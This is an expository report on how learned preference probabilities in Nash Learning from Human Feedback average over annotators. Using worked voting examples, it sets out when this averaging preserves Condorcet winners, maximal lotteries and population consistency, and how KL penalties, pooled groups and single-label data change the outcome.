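# How averaging over annotators inside a learned preference model affects Condorcet guarantees

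## What does a learned preference probability measure, and how does game-theoretic training use it?

Developers of large language models usually finish training with a stage that relies on human judgment of whole responses. People find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write down what makes a response good, so developers collect comparisons. An annotator, either a person or an AI judge standing in for one, reads a prompt and two responses and chooses between them. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these choices to fit a model that scores each response, then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

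*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposed doing without the score. In this method (NLHF), the fitted model takes both responses at once and outputs the probability that an annotator would prefer the first. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and training looks for one that no rival policy beats in such comparisons. The appeal comes from voting theory, since NLHF should select a response that would win a majority vote against every alternative, if one exists. But the "votes" are the fitted model's outputs, and each is already an average over people and occasions.

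### From a label to a probability

Munos and colleagues used human judgments of Reddit post summaries in their experiments, with 92,820 comparisons in the training set. An invented record of this type follows.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt x | A post whose author wonders whether to lend a brother money a second time |
| Response y | "My brother never repaid his first loan and wants another. Should I refuse?" |
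| Response y′ | "I need advice about a family problem involving money." |
| Label | y is better |

The training data contain only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, with no record of who chose or under what circumstances.

The preference model starts out as an ordinary language model. It receives a template that casts it as an expert rater, followed by the post, the two summaries and a request for the answer 1 or 2. Munos and colleagues take one raw output number at the last position and pass it through a sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the learned preference probability, P(y ≻ y′ | x). Training on human labels then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one:

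L(θ) = − average over records of log P_θ(y_w ≻ y_l | x)

A record adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave the chosen response a probability near 1, and a great deal if the model gave it a probability near 0. Suppose that n records contain the same prompt and pair, and that k of them favour y. Together they contribute −k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = k/n. Ten labels of which seven favour y therefore push the model towards 0.7 (own arithmetic). The three dissenting labels lower the output from 1 to 0.7. If each comparison has only one label, the model has to infer such shares from similar comparisons, which is harder.

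On a test set of high-confidence judgments, the preference model agreed with the human label about 78% of the time at its best, compared with 76% for a score-based model of the same size. Agreement depends only on whether the model's output falls on the correct side of 0.5, so it is weak evidence about whether an output of 0.7 should have been 0.6.

### The game

Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that a response from policy π beats a response from policy π′, averaged over prompts. The NLHF objective is

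π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

The solution is the policy with the highest win probability against its strongest opponent. The two players' win probabilities sum to one and the game is symmetric, so the minimax theorem implies that each player can guarantee exactly one half. Such a policy therefore wins at least half the time against any opponent, a property that *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) also attributes to NLHF. If both players use it, neither gains by switching alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

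Training approaches this solution in small steps. The algorithm draws a prompt x, then samples a response y from the current policy and a response y′ from an opponent. In the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and a reference policy μ, which is the language model before this stage of training. The preference model returns P(y ≻ y′ | x), and the annotators' comparisons affect the policy only through this number. The update shifts the probability of y in proportion to P − 1/2, minus a penalty for moving away from μ.

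Munos and colleagues also describe a variant with no preference model, in which a human judges each pair during training and the update uses a 1 or a 0 in place of P. The expected update is the same, so removing the model would not remove the averaging, which would happen across updates instead of inside the model.

The penalty for leaving μ makes the equilibrium unique but also changes it. At the penalised equilibrium, each response has a probability proportional to μ(y | x) · exp(P(y ≻ π* | x)/τ), where π* is the equilibrium policy and τ sets the strength of the penalty. This follows from the payoffs that Munos and colleagues define. They trained with τ = 0.008. At that value, if one response's win rate against π* is 0.1 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are e^12.5, or about 270,000, times what they are under μ (own arithmetic). Even so, every response that μ can produce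 keeps a nonzero probability. Claims that NLHF selects exactly one response refer to the game without the penalty.

### Condorcet winners, margins and lotteries

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses an example in which five people name their favourite colour and the only possible responses are "red", "green" and "blue". From best to worst, two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Each cell below gives the share of people who prefer the row's colour to the column's.

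| | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | – | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| green | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |
| blue | 0.6 | 0.6 | – |

The majority margin between two responses is P(y ≻ y′ | x) minus P(y′ ≻ y | x). Blue leads both red and green by 0.2, while red leads green by 1.0. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats each other response with probability above one half, which here is blue. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one. For the game, *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires the solution to be unique and equal to the Condorcet winner. Unpenalised NLHF meets this requirement. In the table, a policy that always answers "blue" wins with probability at least one half against any policy, and a policy that sometimes answers anything else loses to it.

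The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one score and treats the probability of preferring one response to another as a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and freely adjustable scores, fitting this model ranks responses by their average win rate, which is known as the Borda rule. Under this rule, red comes first with an average of 0.7, ahead of blue at 0.6 and green at 0.2, because its unanimous win over green outweighs its loss to blue.

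Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this split in a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, trained on 2,048 simulated comparisons. The version trained on scores answered "red" almost every time, and the version trained with a game-theoretic method answered "blue". The experiment used only one prompt and three one-word answers, but it shows that the result the theorem predicts can occur with an actual training algorithm.

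A Condorcet winner need not exist. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of three people with the rankings red–blue–green, green–red–blue and blue–green–red. Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two to one. Voting theorists handle such cases with the maximal lottery, a probability mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. Here it gives each colour a probability of one third, and the trained model returned each colour in about 33% of its answers. When a Condorcet winner exists, the maximal lottery puts all its weight on that response. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the NLHF solution is the maximal lottery when there is one prompt, a finite set of responses and no penalty. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) reports the same correspondence, as well as the one between unpenalised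 RLHF and Borda.

The lottery depends on more of the matrix than the Condorcet winner does. In a three-way cycle, each response receives a weight proportional to the margin between the other two. If the share preferring red to blue rose from two thirds to 90% and nothing else changed, green would get about 55% and red and blue about 23% each (own arithmetic). Green's weight rises because green beats red, so the mixture needs more green to offset red's larger margin over blue.

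Errors in P therefore have different effects in the two cases. Shi and colleagues prove that Condorcet consistency holds under any distortion of the probabilities that keeps each of them on the correct side of one half. A model that outputs 0.95 where the true share is 0.6 still leads to the correct winner. But a three-point error can reverse a comparison where the true share is 0.52, and in a cycle even an error that reverses no comparison can change the mixture.

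### Whose choices the average contains

Munos and colleagues suggest interpreting P(y ≻ y′ | x) as the probability that "a randomly chosen human" prefers y to y′ given x. In their derivation, which assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any pattern, the cross-entropy fit converges to the probability that a human Z, drawn from a distribution ν over humans, prefers y to y′. They conclude that a preference model, unlike a Bradley–Terry score, does not depend on which policies generated the responses, though they grant that some dependence may remain with finite data. The derivation also assumes that the labels were collected by drawing Z from the same ν for every prompt and every pair of responses, which the loss function does not enforce.

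Even when every comparison uses the same ν, the makeup of ν affects the outcome. Munos and colleagues consider three types of people whose combined preferences over y₁, y₂ and y₃ form a cycle. If the first type makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the others 1/3 + ε/2 each, the equilibrium gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each and y₃ a probability of 1/3 − ε. Recruiting ten percentage points too few of the first type would cut y₃ from 33% to 23% (own arithmetic). They present this smooth change as an advantage, since score-based training would jump from one response to another as ε changes sign.

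Preferences can vary with circumstances as well as between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is absent from the model's input. In their leading example, the hidden context is income. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. Most of the feedback disfavours information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, and the assistant learns to offer less of it. Hidden context can also be the day of the week or the instruction an annotator worked under. One well-known dataset, for example, combines comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues list a related difficulty among the limits of their approach, since an answer that suits a comedy show may be out of place at work.

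Siththaranjan and colleagues write the preference probability as an average over hidden contexts, again with a single distribution for all pairs. Dropping that restriction gives the general form. Let p_i(y ≻ y′ | x, z) be the probability that annotator i chooses y in hidden context z. Let w(i, z | x, y, y′) be the share of labels for this prompt and this pair that come from annotator i in context z. The fit converges to the probability of the label given the model's inputs, and the law of total probability then yields

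P(y ≻ y′ | x) = Σ_i Σ_z w(i, z | x, y, y′) · p_i(y ≻ y′ | x, z).

The "randomly chosen human" is the special case in which w follows ν everywhere. Halpern and colleagues use another, in which annotators come from one fixed population and each annotator's choice probability depends on how much better they find one response than the other.

In general, the weights may depend on the prompt and the pair through the assignment, the process that decides which annotator labels which comparison. For example, a developer may send medical prompts to clinicians, users may rate only answers to their own questions, and annotators may skip pairs they find unpleasant. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) frames this as causal inference, with the response pair as the treatment, the label as the outcome, and the prompt as a context that may influence both. It flags unobserved influences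 as especially troublesome when labels are missing for reasons related to what they would have been. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) identifies individual users' traits as one such influence, because they can affect both which comparisons users see and which responses they choose.

Shifting the annotators' weights on a single pair can change the winner. In the five-person example, blue beats red by 0.6 to 0.4 if everyone labels equally often. If the two people who favour red supply 60% of the labels on that pair, P(blue ≻ red) falls to 0.4, and red, which still beats green unanimously, becomes the Condorcet winner even though no one's preferences have changed (own arithmetic). Such a shift could not happen systematically in Maura-Rivero and colleagues' simulation, because their procedure picked a pair and then drew a person from the whole population regardless of the pair.

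The weighted set of annotators behind a given probability is its electorate. The fitting procedure does not ensure that all cells of the matrix share the same electorate, and the average is a vote count only under further conditions. The theorems on NLHF take the matrix of probabilities as given and guarantee that, if one response beats all the others in that matrix, the unpenalised game selects it. They do not establish which group of annotators, if any, prefers that response by majority.

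## When is averaging over annotators the same as counting votes?

The average is a vote count when every annotator has a fixed choice for every pair of responses and the same population judges all the pairs. Each individual probability p_i is then 0 or 1, and the weights w are the same for every pair. If all annotators also have equal weight, P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the fraction of annotators who choose y over y′. A value of 0.6 means that y would win a two-way vote by 60% to 40%.

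Much of the theory of NLHF starts from this case. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each annotator ranks all the responses without ties, and defines P as the expected fraction of individuals who prefer one response to another. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) builds P from three types of annotator.

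| Type | Ranking, best to worst | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | α₁ |
| 2 | B, C, A | α₂ |
| 3 | C, A, B | α₃ |

Only type 2 prefers B to A, so A beats B with probability 1 − α₂. Similarly, B beats C with probability 1 − α₃ and C beats A with probability 1 − α₁. If one type makes up more than half the population, its favourite is the Condorcet winner. If every type makes up less than half, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. By my calculation, the unpenalised equilibrium is then a mixture that chooses A with probability 1 − 2α₃, B with probability 1 − 2α₁ and C with probability 1 − 2α₂.

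### Why pairwise shares are enough

A table of pairwise shares contains less information than a full set of ballots. Suppose half of one electorate ranks three responses a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. In a second electorate, half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b. Every two-way vote is tied in both, so P is identical, but a is the favourite of half the people in the first electorate and of nobody in the second (own arithmetic). A rule that picks an annotator at random and returns that person's favourite would treat the two electorates differently, so P alone is not enough to apply it.

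NLHF does not need the missing information. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) defines a lottery p as maximal if pᵀMq ≥ 0 for every lottery q, where M is the table of majority margins and pᵀMq is the average margin by which a response drawn from p beats a response drawn from q. The definition uses nothing else about the electorate. Voting theorists call rules that depend only on these margins C2 rules, and Halpern and colleagues note that most of the alignment methods in their survey also take only the pairwise probabilities as input. Averaging individual choices into vote shares discards nothing that a C2 rule would use.

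The argument does not require annotators to be consistent, either, because an annotator who always prefers y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁ still casts one vote on each pair. Liu and colleagues rule out such cyclic preferences, arguing that a model could not be aligned even with one person who held them. But Brandl and colleagues point out that maximal lotteries keep their main properties when individual preferences are incomplete or cyclic.

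Vote shares also give two familiar democratic properties. If everyone prefers y to y′, then P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1, and Brandl and colleagues note that a maximal lottery never selects y′. Liu and colleagues add a converse to the Condorcet guarantee. When no vote is tied, the unpenalised game has an equilibrium that always returns the same response only if a Condorcet winner exists. Cycles among the other responses do not matter. In one of their examples, three responses beat each other in a cycle, but a fourth beats them with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so the equilibrium always returns the fourth.

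The guarantee concerns a single winner only when a Condorcet winner exists. For three responses, Liu and colleagues sampled population shares for the six possible rankings and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. As the number of responses n grows, the probability of a Condorcet winner tends to zero if a fixed number of annotators draw their rankings independently from a model in which no response is vastly stronger than another. With three annotators, it falls roughly as 1/√n.

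Condorcet winners appear to be more common in elections. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters and a spatial model of preferences that political scientists often use, where a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% of the time with fifty. Annotators' preferences over a language model's responses will be closer to these simulations if annotators judge along a few shared dimensions than if their judgments have a large random component. If the random component is large, NLHF will mostly return mixtures.

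### Two examples from Munos and colleagues

Munos and colleagues construct a cycle like the one among red, blue and green from annotators' scores. Three annotators, each equally likely to be asked, score three responses and, given any two, always choose the one they scored higher.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| y₂ | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| y₃ | 3 | 5 | 7 |

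Annotators 1 and 3 prefer y₁ to y₂, annotators 2 and 3 prefer y₂ to y₃, and annotators 1 and 2 prefer y₃ to y₁, so each preference in the cycle has probability 2/3. Every response has an average score of 5, so averaging the scores would not separate them either, and the equilibrium is again an equal mixture of the three (own arithmetic). Counting the annotators' votes would produce the same cycle, so a cycle in P is not evidence that averaging has misrepresented anyone.

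Their example with three types of people, whose equilibrium shifts smoothly with the imbalance ε, takes a little more work. Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂. Each type is indifferent on the other two pairs and chooses between those responses with probability 1/2. Type 1 has a share of 1/3 − ε and the others 1/3 + ε/2 each, so

P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = (1/3 − ε) · 1 + (2/3 + ε) · 1/2 = 2/3 − ε/2.

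The same calculation gives P(y₁ ≻ y₃) = P(y₃ ≻ y₂) = 2/3 + ε/4. Doubling each probability and subtracting one gives margins of 1/3 − ε for y₂ over y₁, and 1/3 + ε/2 for both y₁ over y₃ and y₃ over y₂. The margins sum to one, so each response's probability is the margin between the other two responses. This gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each and y₃ a probability of 1/3 − ε, as Munos and colleagues report.

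The mixture changes linearly with ε for ε between −1/3 and 1/3. Score-based training produces a jump because the order of the average win rates reverses when ε changes sign. These rates are 1/2 + 3ε/8 for y₁, 1/2 for y₃ and 1/2 − 3ε/8 for y₂ (own arithmetic). The calculation supports the claim that the equilibrium changes smoothly within this cycle, although it can still jump where a majority changes sides.

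Munos and colleagues also consider the near-even mixture better aligned with the diversity of human preferences, because each type favours one of the responses. This is less convincing when the shares are unequal, because the probability of y₃ equals the share of type 1, which has no preference about y₃. If type 1 grew to two thirds, y₃ would receive two thirds of the probability, while y₂, which type 1 prefers to y₁, would fall to one sixth (own arithmetic). As type 1 grows, y₂ beats y₁ more heavily, so the mixture must put more weight on y₃ to counter y₂.

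Fixed rankings can produce similar results. If Pásztor and colleagues' types have shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, A gets a probability of 50%, B 20% and C 30% (my calculation). C gets more than B, although fewer people rank it first. The mixture is hard to beat in pairwise votes, which is a different goal from giving each group its proportional share of answers.

### What pooling groups preserves

Preference datasets usually combine groups of annotators, such as workers from several countries or from successive rounds of hiring. Brandl and colleagues call a rule population-consistent if any lottery it selects for each of two separate electorates is also one it selects for their union. Maximal lotteries have this property. Suppose p is maximal for two groups with margin tables M₁ and M₂. If the first group makes up a share λ of the union, the pooled table is λM₁ + (1 − λ)M₂. Against any response,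 p's average margin in the pooled table is therefore a weighted average of its margins in the two groups. Both of those are nonnegative, so the pooled margin is also nonnegative, and p is maximal for the union.

Population-consistency is unusual among rules that respect majorities. The Borda rule, which idealised score-based training follows, is population-consistent but can pass over a Condorcet winner. Young and Levenglick proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule that returns a set of winners, without probabilities, can be population-consistent, but a rule that returns lotteries can be both. Brandl and Brandt (2026) report in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that the conflict for rules without lotteries already appears with three alternatives and at most nine voters.

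Brandl and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that is consistent both when electorates merge and when variants of a response are added. Responses are variants if every annotator ranks them next to each other. The second condition means that adding a variant of one response must not change the probabilities of unrelated responses. This property is useful for language models because they can phrase one answer in thousands of ways, and Halpern and colleagues describe sensitivity to near-copies as a weakness of score-based training. The original theorem describes electorates by the fraction of people with each ranking, and Brandl and Brandt extend it to finite numbers of voters.

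Population consistency depends more on accurate shares than the Condorcet guarantee does. Shi and colleagues show that a game with payoff Ψ(P) instead of P is Condorcet-consistent exactly when Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t > 1/2 and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t < 1/2. Cubing each margin meets this condition, but Brandl and colleagues show that it breaks population consistency when there are more than three responses. A preference model that exaggerates lopsided votes in this way would still identify every Condorcet winner, but it could reject a mixture that is maximal in each of two groups.

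Pooling is useful to a developer when countries agree. If the same response is the Condorcet winner among annotators in every country, it also wins in the pooled data, whatever each country's share. This holds even if the shares differ from pair to pair, because each of the winner's pooled probabilities is an average of numbers above one half. Agreement on a mixture of responses is less robust to such differences, because the proof for lotteries uses the same λ in every cell of the table.

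### What pooling does not preserve

Groups that disagree have no similar protection. Suppose five clinicians and five patients compare a technical, a plain and a brief answer to a medical question. Three clinicians rank them technical, plain, brief, and two rank them plain, brief, technical. Three patients rank them brief, plain, technical, and two rank them plain, technical, brief. The table gives the vote shares, calculated for this report.

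| Comparison | Clinicians | Patients | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical over plain | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Technical over brief | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Plain over brief | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The technical answer is the Condorcet winner among clinicians, and the brief answer is the Condorcet winner among patients. In the pooled data the plain answer beats both by 70% to 30%, although it would lose a vote within either group. This may well be a good result, since all ten people rank the plain answer first or second.

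Pooling can also turn two clear winners into a cycle. For example, one group might have two annotators of Pásztor and colleagues' type 1, whose winner is A, and a second group might have two of type 2 and one of type 3. In the second group, B beats each alternative by two votes to one. Combining the groups gives the three types shares of 40%, 40% and 20%. Because each share is below one half, the pooled votes form a cycle. The equilibrium then returns A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each (own arithmetic), although neither group would have chosen C.

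Both outcomes result from treating the two groups as one electorate, not from a counting error. We cannot tell from P alone that the groups had different winners.

### The conditions behind the argument

Liu et al. and Pásztor et al. define P so that it counts votes, but a developer working from real labels has to show that it does. If P is written as the weighted average of each annotator i's choice probability p_i in hidden context z, the argument needs five conditions.

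| Condition | Formal requirement | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed choices | Each p_i is 0 or 1 | An annotator would choose y on seven occasions out of ten |
| One electorate for all pairs | The annotators' weights do not depend on y or y′ | Experts label some pairs and volunteers label others |
| The intended electorate | The weights match the people whose majority the developer wants | Contract workers supply the labels for a product that schoolchildren use |
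| No hidden context | p_i does not depend on z | An annotator prefers a joke at home and a plain answer at work |
| A model that reproduces the shares | The model's output equals the true average | The model outputs 0.45 where the share is 0.55 |

With fixed choices, one electorate and no hidden context, the true average is a vote share among some weighted group of people. Someone who supplies a third of the labels on every pair has a third of the votes, and the game uses the resulting majority even if the developer wanted one vote per person. The electorate may differ from prompt to prompt without creating a cycle, since an unrestricted policy can choose its responses to each prompt separately. But if the electorate does differ, the developer can't say that one population approved the model's behaviour as a whole.

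These conditions are sufficient for the guarantee, but the Condorcet part can still hold when some are violated, because only an error that reverses one of the winner's own comparisons can change the outcome. Mixtures are more sensitive to errors. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments replace the labels on each comparison with the majority label before training. A preference model that learned those majority labels perfectly would preserve every Condorcet winner, but the 60–20–20 mixture above would become an even three-way split (own arithmetic).

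### What the penalty changes

Even if all five conditions held, ordinary NLHF would not be Condorcet-consistent, because it penalizes moving away from the reference policy μ. Liu and colleagues prove their result for the game in which this penalty's weight tends to zero. With a positive weight τ, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but do not always choose the best one.

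For two responses, the formula for the penalised equilibrium becomes a simple ratio. If y beats z with probability 1/2 + δ, its win rate against any mixture of the two is higher than z's by exactly δ, so

π(y)/π(z) = (μ(y)/μ(z)) · e^(δ/τ).

The majority's choice is therefore the more likely answer only if the reference policy favours z by less than a factor of e^(δ/τ). With the τ of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used, this factor is about 270,000 for a vote of 60% to 40%, as given earlier, but only about 12 for a vote of 52% to 48% (own arithmetic).

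Long responses can differ in probability by even the larger factor. A language model computes the probability of a response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or parts of words. If y and z have 100 tokens each and those of y are on average 12% less probable under μ, then z starts with an advantage of more than 300,000 to one and remains the more likely response despite losing the vote (own arithmetic). The disadvantage is smaller for an answer that μ can phrase in many ways, since the probabilities of the different versions add up.

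In a related example from Munos and colleagues, with no cycle and no disagreement about P, response y₂ beats y₁ with probability 9/10 and y₃ with probability 9/11, so it is the Condorcet winner. If policies must give y₁ twice the probability of y₂, the best one always answers y₃. It beats the permitted policy that never uses y₃ with probability 50/99. They note that a strong penalty on part of the decision can have almost the same effect as this restriction.

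The penalty preserves population consistency. At a penalised equilibrium, log π(y) − log μ(y) equals the win rate of y against π, divided by τ, plus a constant. If the same π satisfies this equation in two groups, with the same μ and τ, averaging the two equations shows that π also satisfies the equation for the pooled probabilities (own arithmetic).

Reducing τ brings the solution closer to the Condorcet winner, but the weaker penalty also lets the policy move towards responses for which the estimated vote shares may be less reliable. One reason Munos and colleagues give for the penalty is that a preference model may be more accurate on responses that the reference policy tends to produce.

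## Does the model learn a share of people when each comparison is labelled once?

A preference model can reproduce vote shares only if its training labels contain information about them. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, note that usually at most one annotator labels each comparison, because a second label would double the cost. The dataset then records that one person chose y on one occasion, but not what share of people would have chosen it.

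Cross-entropy training pushes the output for a pair towards the share of its labels that favour y. With one label, that share is 0 or 1, so a model that could fit every pair separately would output only 0s and 1s. Real preference models output values in between because they use the same parameters for all prompts and responses and can't fit every label individually. An output of 0.6 is an average over comparisons that the model treats as similar, most of which involved other prompts and other people.

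### What single labels do to a Condorcet winner

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and B and C tie, so A is the Condorcet winner. The developer collects one label per pair, each from a different randomly chosen annotator, and the model fits these labels exactly. The table gives the possible results (own arithmetic).

| Labels | Probability | Unpenalised NLHF returns |
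|---|---|---|
| A wins both its comparisons | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | A |
| B wins both its comparisons | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | B |
| C wins both its comparisons | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | C |
| A cycle, in either direction | 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.24 | Each with probability 1/3 |

A is the labelled winner in just over a third of such datasets, while B or C is the labelled winner in 40% of them. Averaged over datasets, the policy returns A only 44% of the time. Extra labels only slowly raise the chance that A wins both comparisons. It would be 47% if the developer took the majority of five labels on each pair, and about 96% even with 101 labels per pair (own arithmetic).

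A labelled cycle also undermines unanimity. If each person ranks the responses consistently, a maximal lottery never selects a response that everyone ranks below some other response. But three labels from three different people can form a cycle that fits no ranking. The model then outputs P(A ≻ B) = 1, yet the equilibrium still returns B a third of the time.

Often one annotator labels several pairs for the same prompt. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's account of training InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, in which each annotator ranked between four and nine responses. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 comparisons, which cannot form a cycle. The labelled winner is that annotator's favourite, so a model that fitted the labels exactly would rank one randomly chosen annotator's favourite first on each prompt. In the example, the probability that this favourite is A ranges from 20%, if the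 people who prefer A to B overlap as little as possible with those who prefer A to C, to 60%, if they are the same people (own arithmetic).

### Which winner score-based training recovers

Xiao and colleagues prove that if exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses, training on those labels produces Bradley–Terry scores that always rank the Condorcet winner first, when there is one. The theorem allows cycles and a different annotator for each pair.

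When every entry in the matrix is 0 or 1, the Borda rule that score-based training follows always ranks a Condorcet winner first, although in general it can pass over one. A response's average win rate is then the fraction of its rivals that it beats. Among n responses, the Condorcet winner has n − 1 wins and every other response has at most n − 2. Single labels do not distinguish unanimous wins from narrow ones, so the effect that put red ahead of blue in the five-person colour example cannot arise.

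The winner in this theorem is the response that wins on the labels, which can differ from the population's winner. In the example with A, B and C, score-based training would rank B or C first in 40% of datasets, and each of these outcomes would satisfy the theorem. Xiao and colleagues offer their result to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite violating standard voting axioms. This explanation requires the labelled winner to usually be the response that most people prefer, which they do not show. They also assume that every pair is labelled, although Halpern and colleagues emphasise that real feedback covers only a sparse set of comparisons. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's consistency in practice "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels.

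The theorem also implies that if a model fitted one-label data exactly, score-based training and NLHF's game-theoretic training would select the same Condorcet winner whenever the labels contained one. NLHF's advantage here therefore depends on intermediate probabilities, which can come from one-label data only through smoothing.

### Where an output of 0.6 comes from

Halpern and colleagues list three ways in which a preference model has to generalise: to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a broader population. An invented example shows how these can be confused. A dataset contains 100 requests for gift advice, each with a long answer, a short answer and one label. The long answer wins 60 times. If the model cannot tell the requests apart, it minimises its loss by outputting 0.6 for the long answer on every request.

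These labels could arise because 60% of people prefer long answers whatever the request. Then 0.6 is a vote share, and the long answer should win every time. The labels could also arise because everyone prefers the long answer on 60 of the requests and the short answer on the other 40. In that case the model gives 0.6 only because it can't distinguish the requests, and a policy that always gives the long answer goes against a unanimous preference on 40 of them.

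The model is calibrated in both cases, so checking its calibration would not show which one applies. Calibration means, for example, that among the comparisons where the model outputs 0.6, 60% of the labels favour the response in question. Collecting a second label from another person on each pair would distinguish the two cases. On these comparisons, two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time if people differ, but always agree if only the requests differ (own arithmetic).

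For any one of the gift requests, 99 of the 100 labels behind the model's output of 0.6 also come from annotators who were judging a different request. If annotators choose what to label, the people who gave those labels may differ systematically from the people whose majority the developer wants.

### Replacing several labels with their majority

Some developers collect several labels per comparison but train only on the majority label. Xiao and colleagues recommend this for score-based training and prove that the scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of pairwise majorities they win. A Condorcet winner wins every pairwise majority, so it ranks first. NLHF also still selects it when trained on majority labels.

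Majority labels discard the margins, which can change the mixture drastically when the preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B with 51% of the vote, B beats C with 70%, and C beats A with 90%. Unpenalised NLHF returns A about 33% of the time, B 66% and C under 2%. After the developer replaces the votes with majority labels, each response gets one third (own arithmetic). C's probability rises because A's two-point lead over B now counts as much as C's 80-point lead over A.

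Majority labels can also change the result of smoothing. Suppose that 55% of people prefer the long answer on 60 of the 100 gift requests, but only 5% prefer it on the other 40. Pooling everyone's labels gives the long answer an average of 35%, so a model that cannot tell the requests apart favours the short answer throughout. If the developer first takes a reliable majority on each request, the long answer receives 60 of the 100 labels and the model favours it throughout (own arithmetic). The policy then matches the majority on 60 requests instead of 40, but on the other 40 it gives the long answer even though 95% of people prefer the short one.

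### Whether models register disagreement

Testing whether a model's outputs match shares of people requires several labels on the same pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels for two datasets that had been published only with combined labels.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Annotators per comparison | 4 | 3 to 5 |
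| Task | Choose a response or a tie, and mark the preference as slight or significant | Score each response from 1 to 5 |
| Diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Agreement (weighted Cohen's κ) | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Cohen's κ is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. A comparison counts as diverging if annotators favoured different responses, unless all of them marked ties or slight preferences. The earlier public release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, so a developer who used it would have seen less disagreement than there was among the annotators.

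Most of the disagreement came from causes other than mistakes. Zhang and colleagues examined samples by hand and found that differences over length contributed to 38% of the diverging cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. Other causes included formatting, refusals and underspecified prompts.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley–Terry models, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on either the majority labels or all the individual labels. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on all labels gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.67, and the model trained on majority labels gave 0.79. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the averages were 0.58 and 0.66. Both models thus smoothed the labels, since their outputs differed much less between agreed preferences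 and ties than the annotators' judgments did.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an output near 0.5 was not a sign that people disagreed. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair has an output closer to 0.5 than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Their Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two much larger published reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40. Training on all the labels instead of the majority label made little difference.

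These models score responses one at a time, and a model that takes both responses as input, as in NLHF, might do better. A confident output on a divisive pair can still be good enough for the Condorcet guarantee, which requires only an output on the correct side of one half. For example, if three out of four annotators prefer y, any output above one half for y is enough. Zhang and colleagues apply a different standard, arguing that an ideal evaluator would treat divisive pairs as ties. Their results are more worrying for close votes and for cycles, which are more sensitive to errors.

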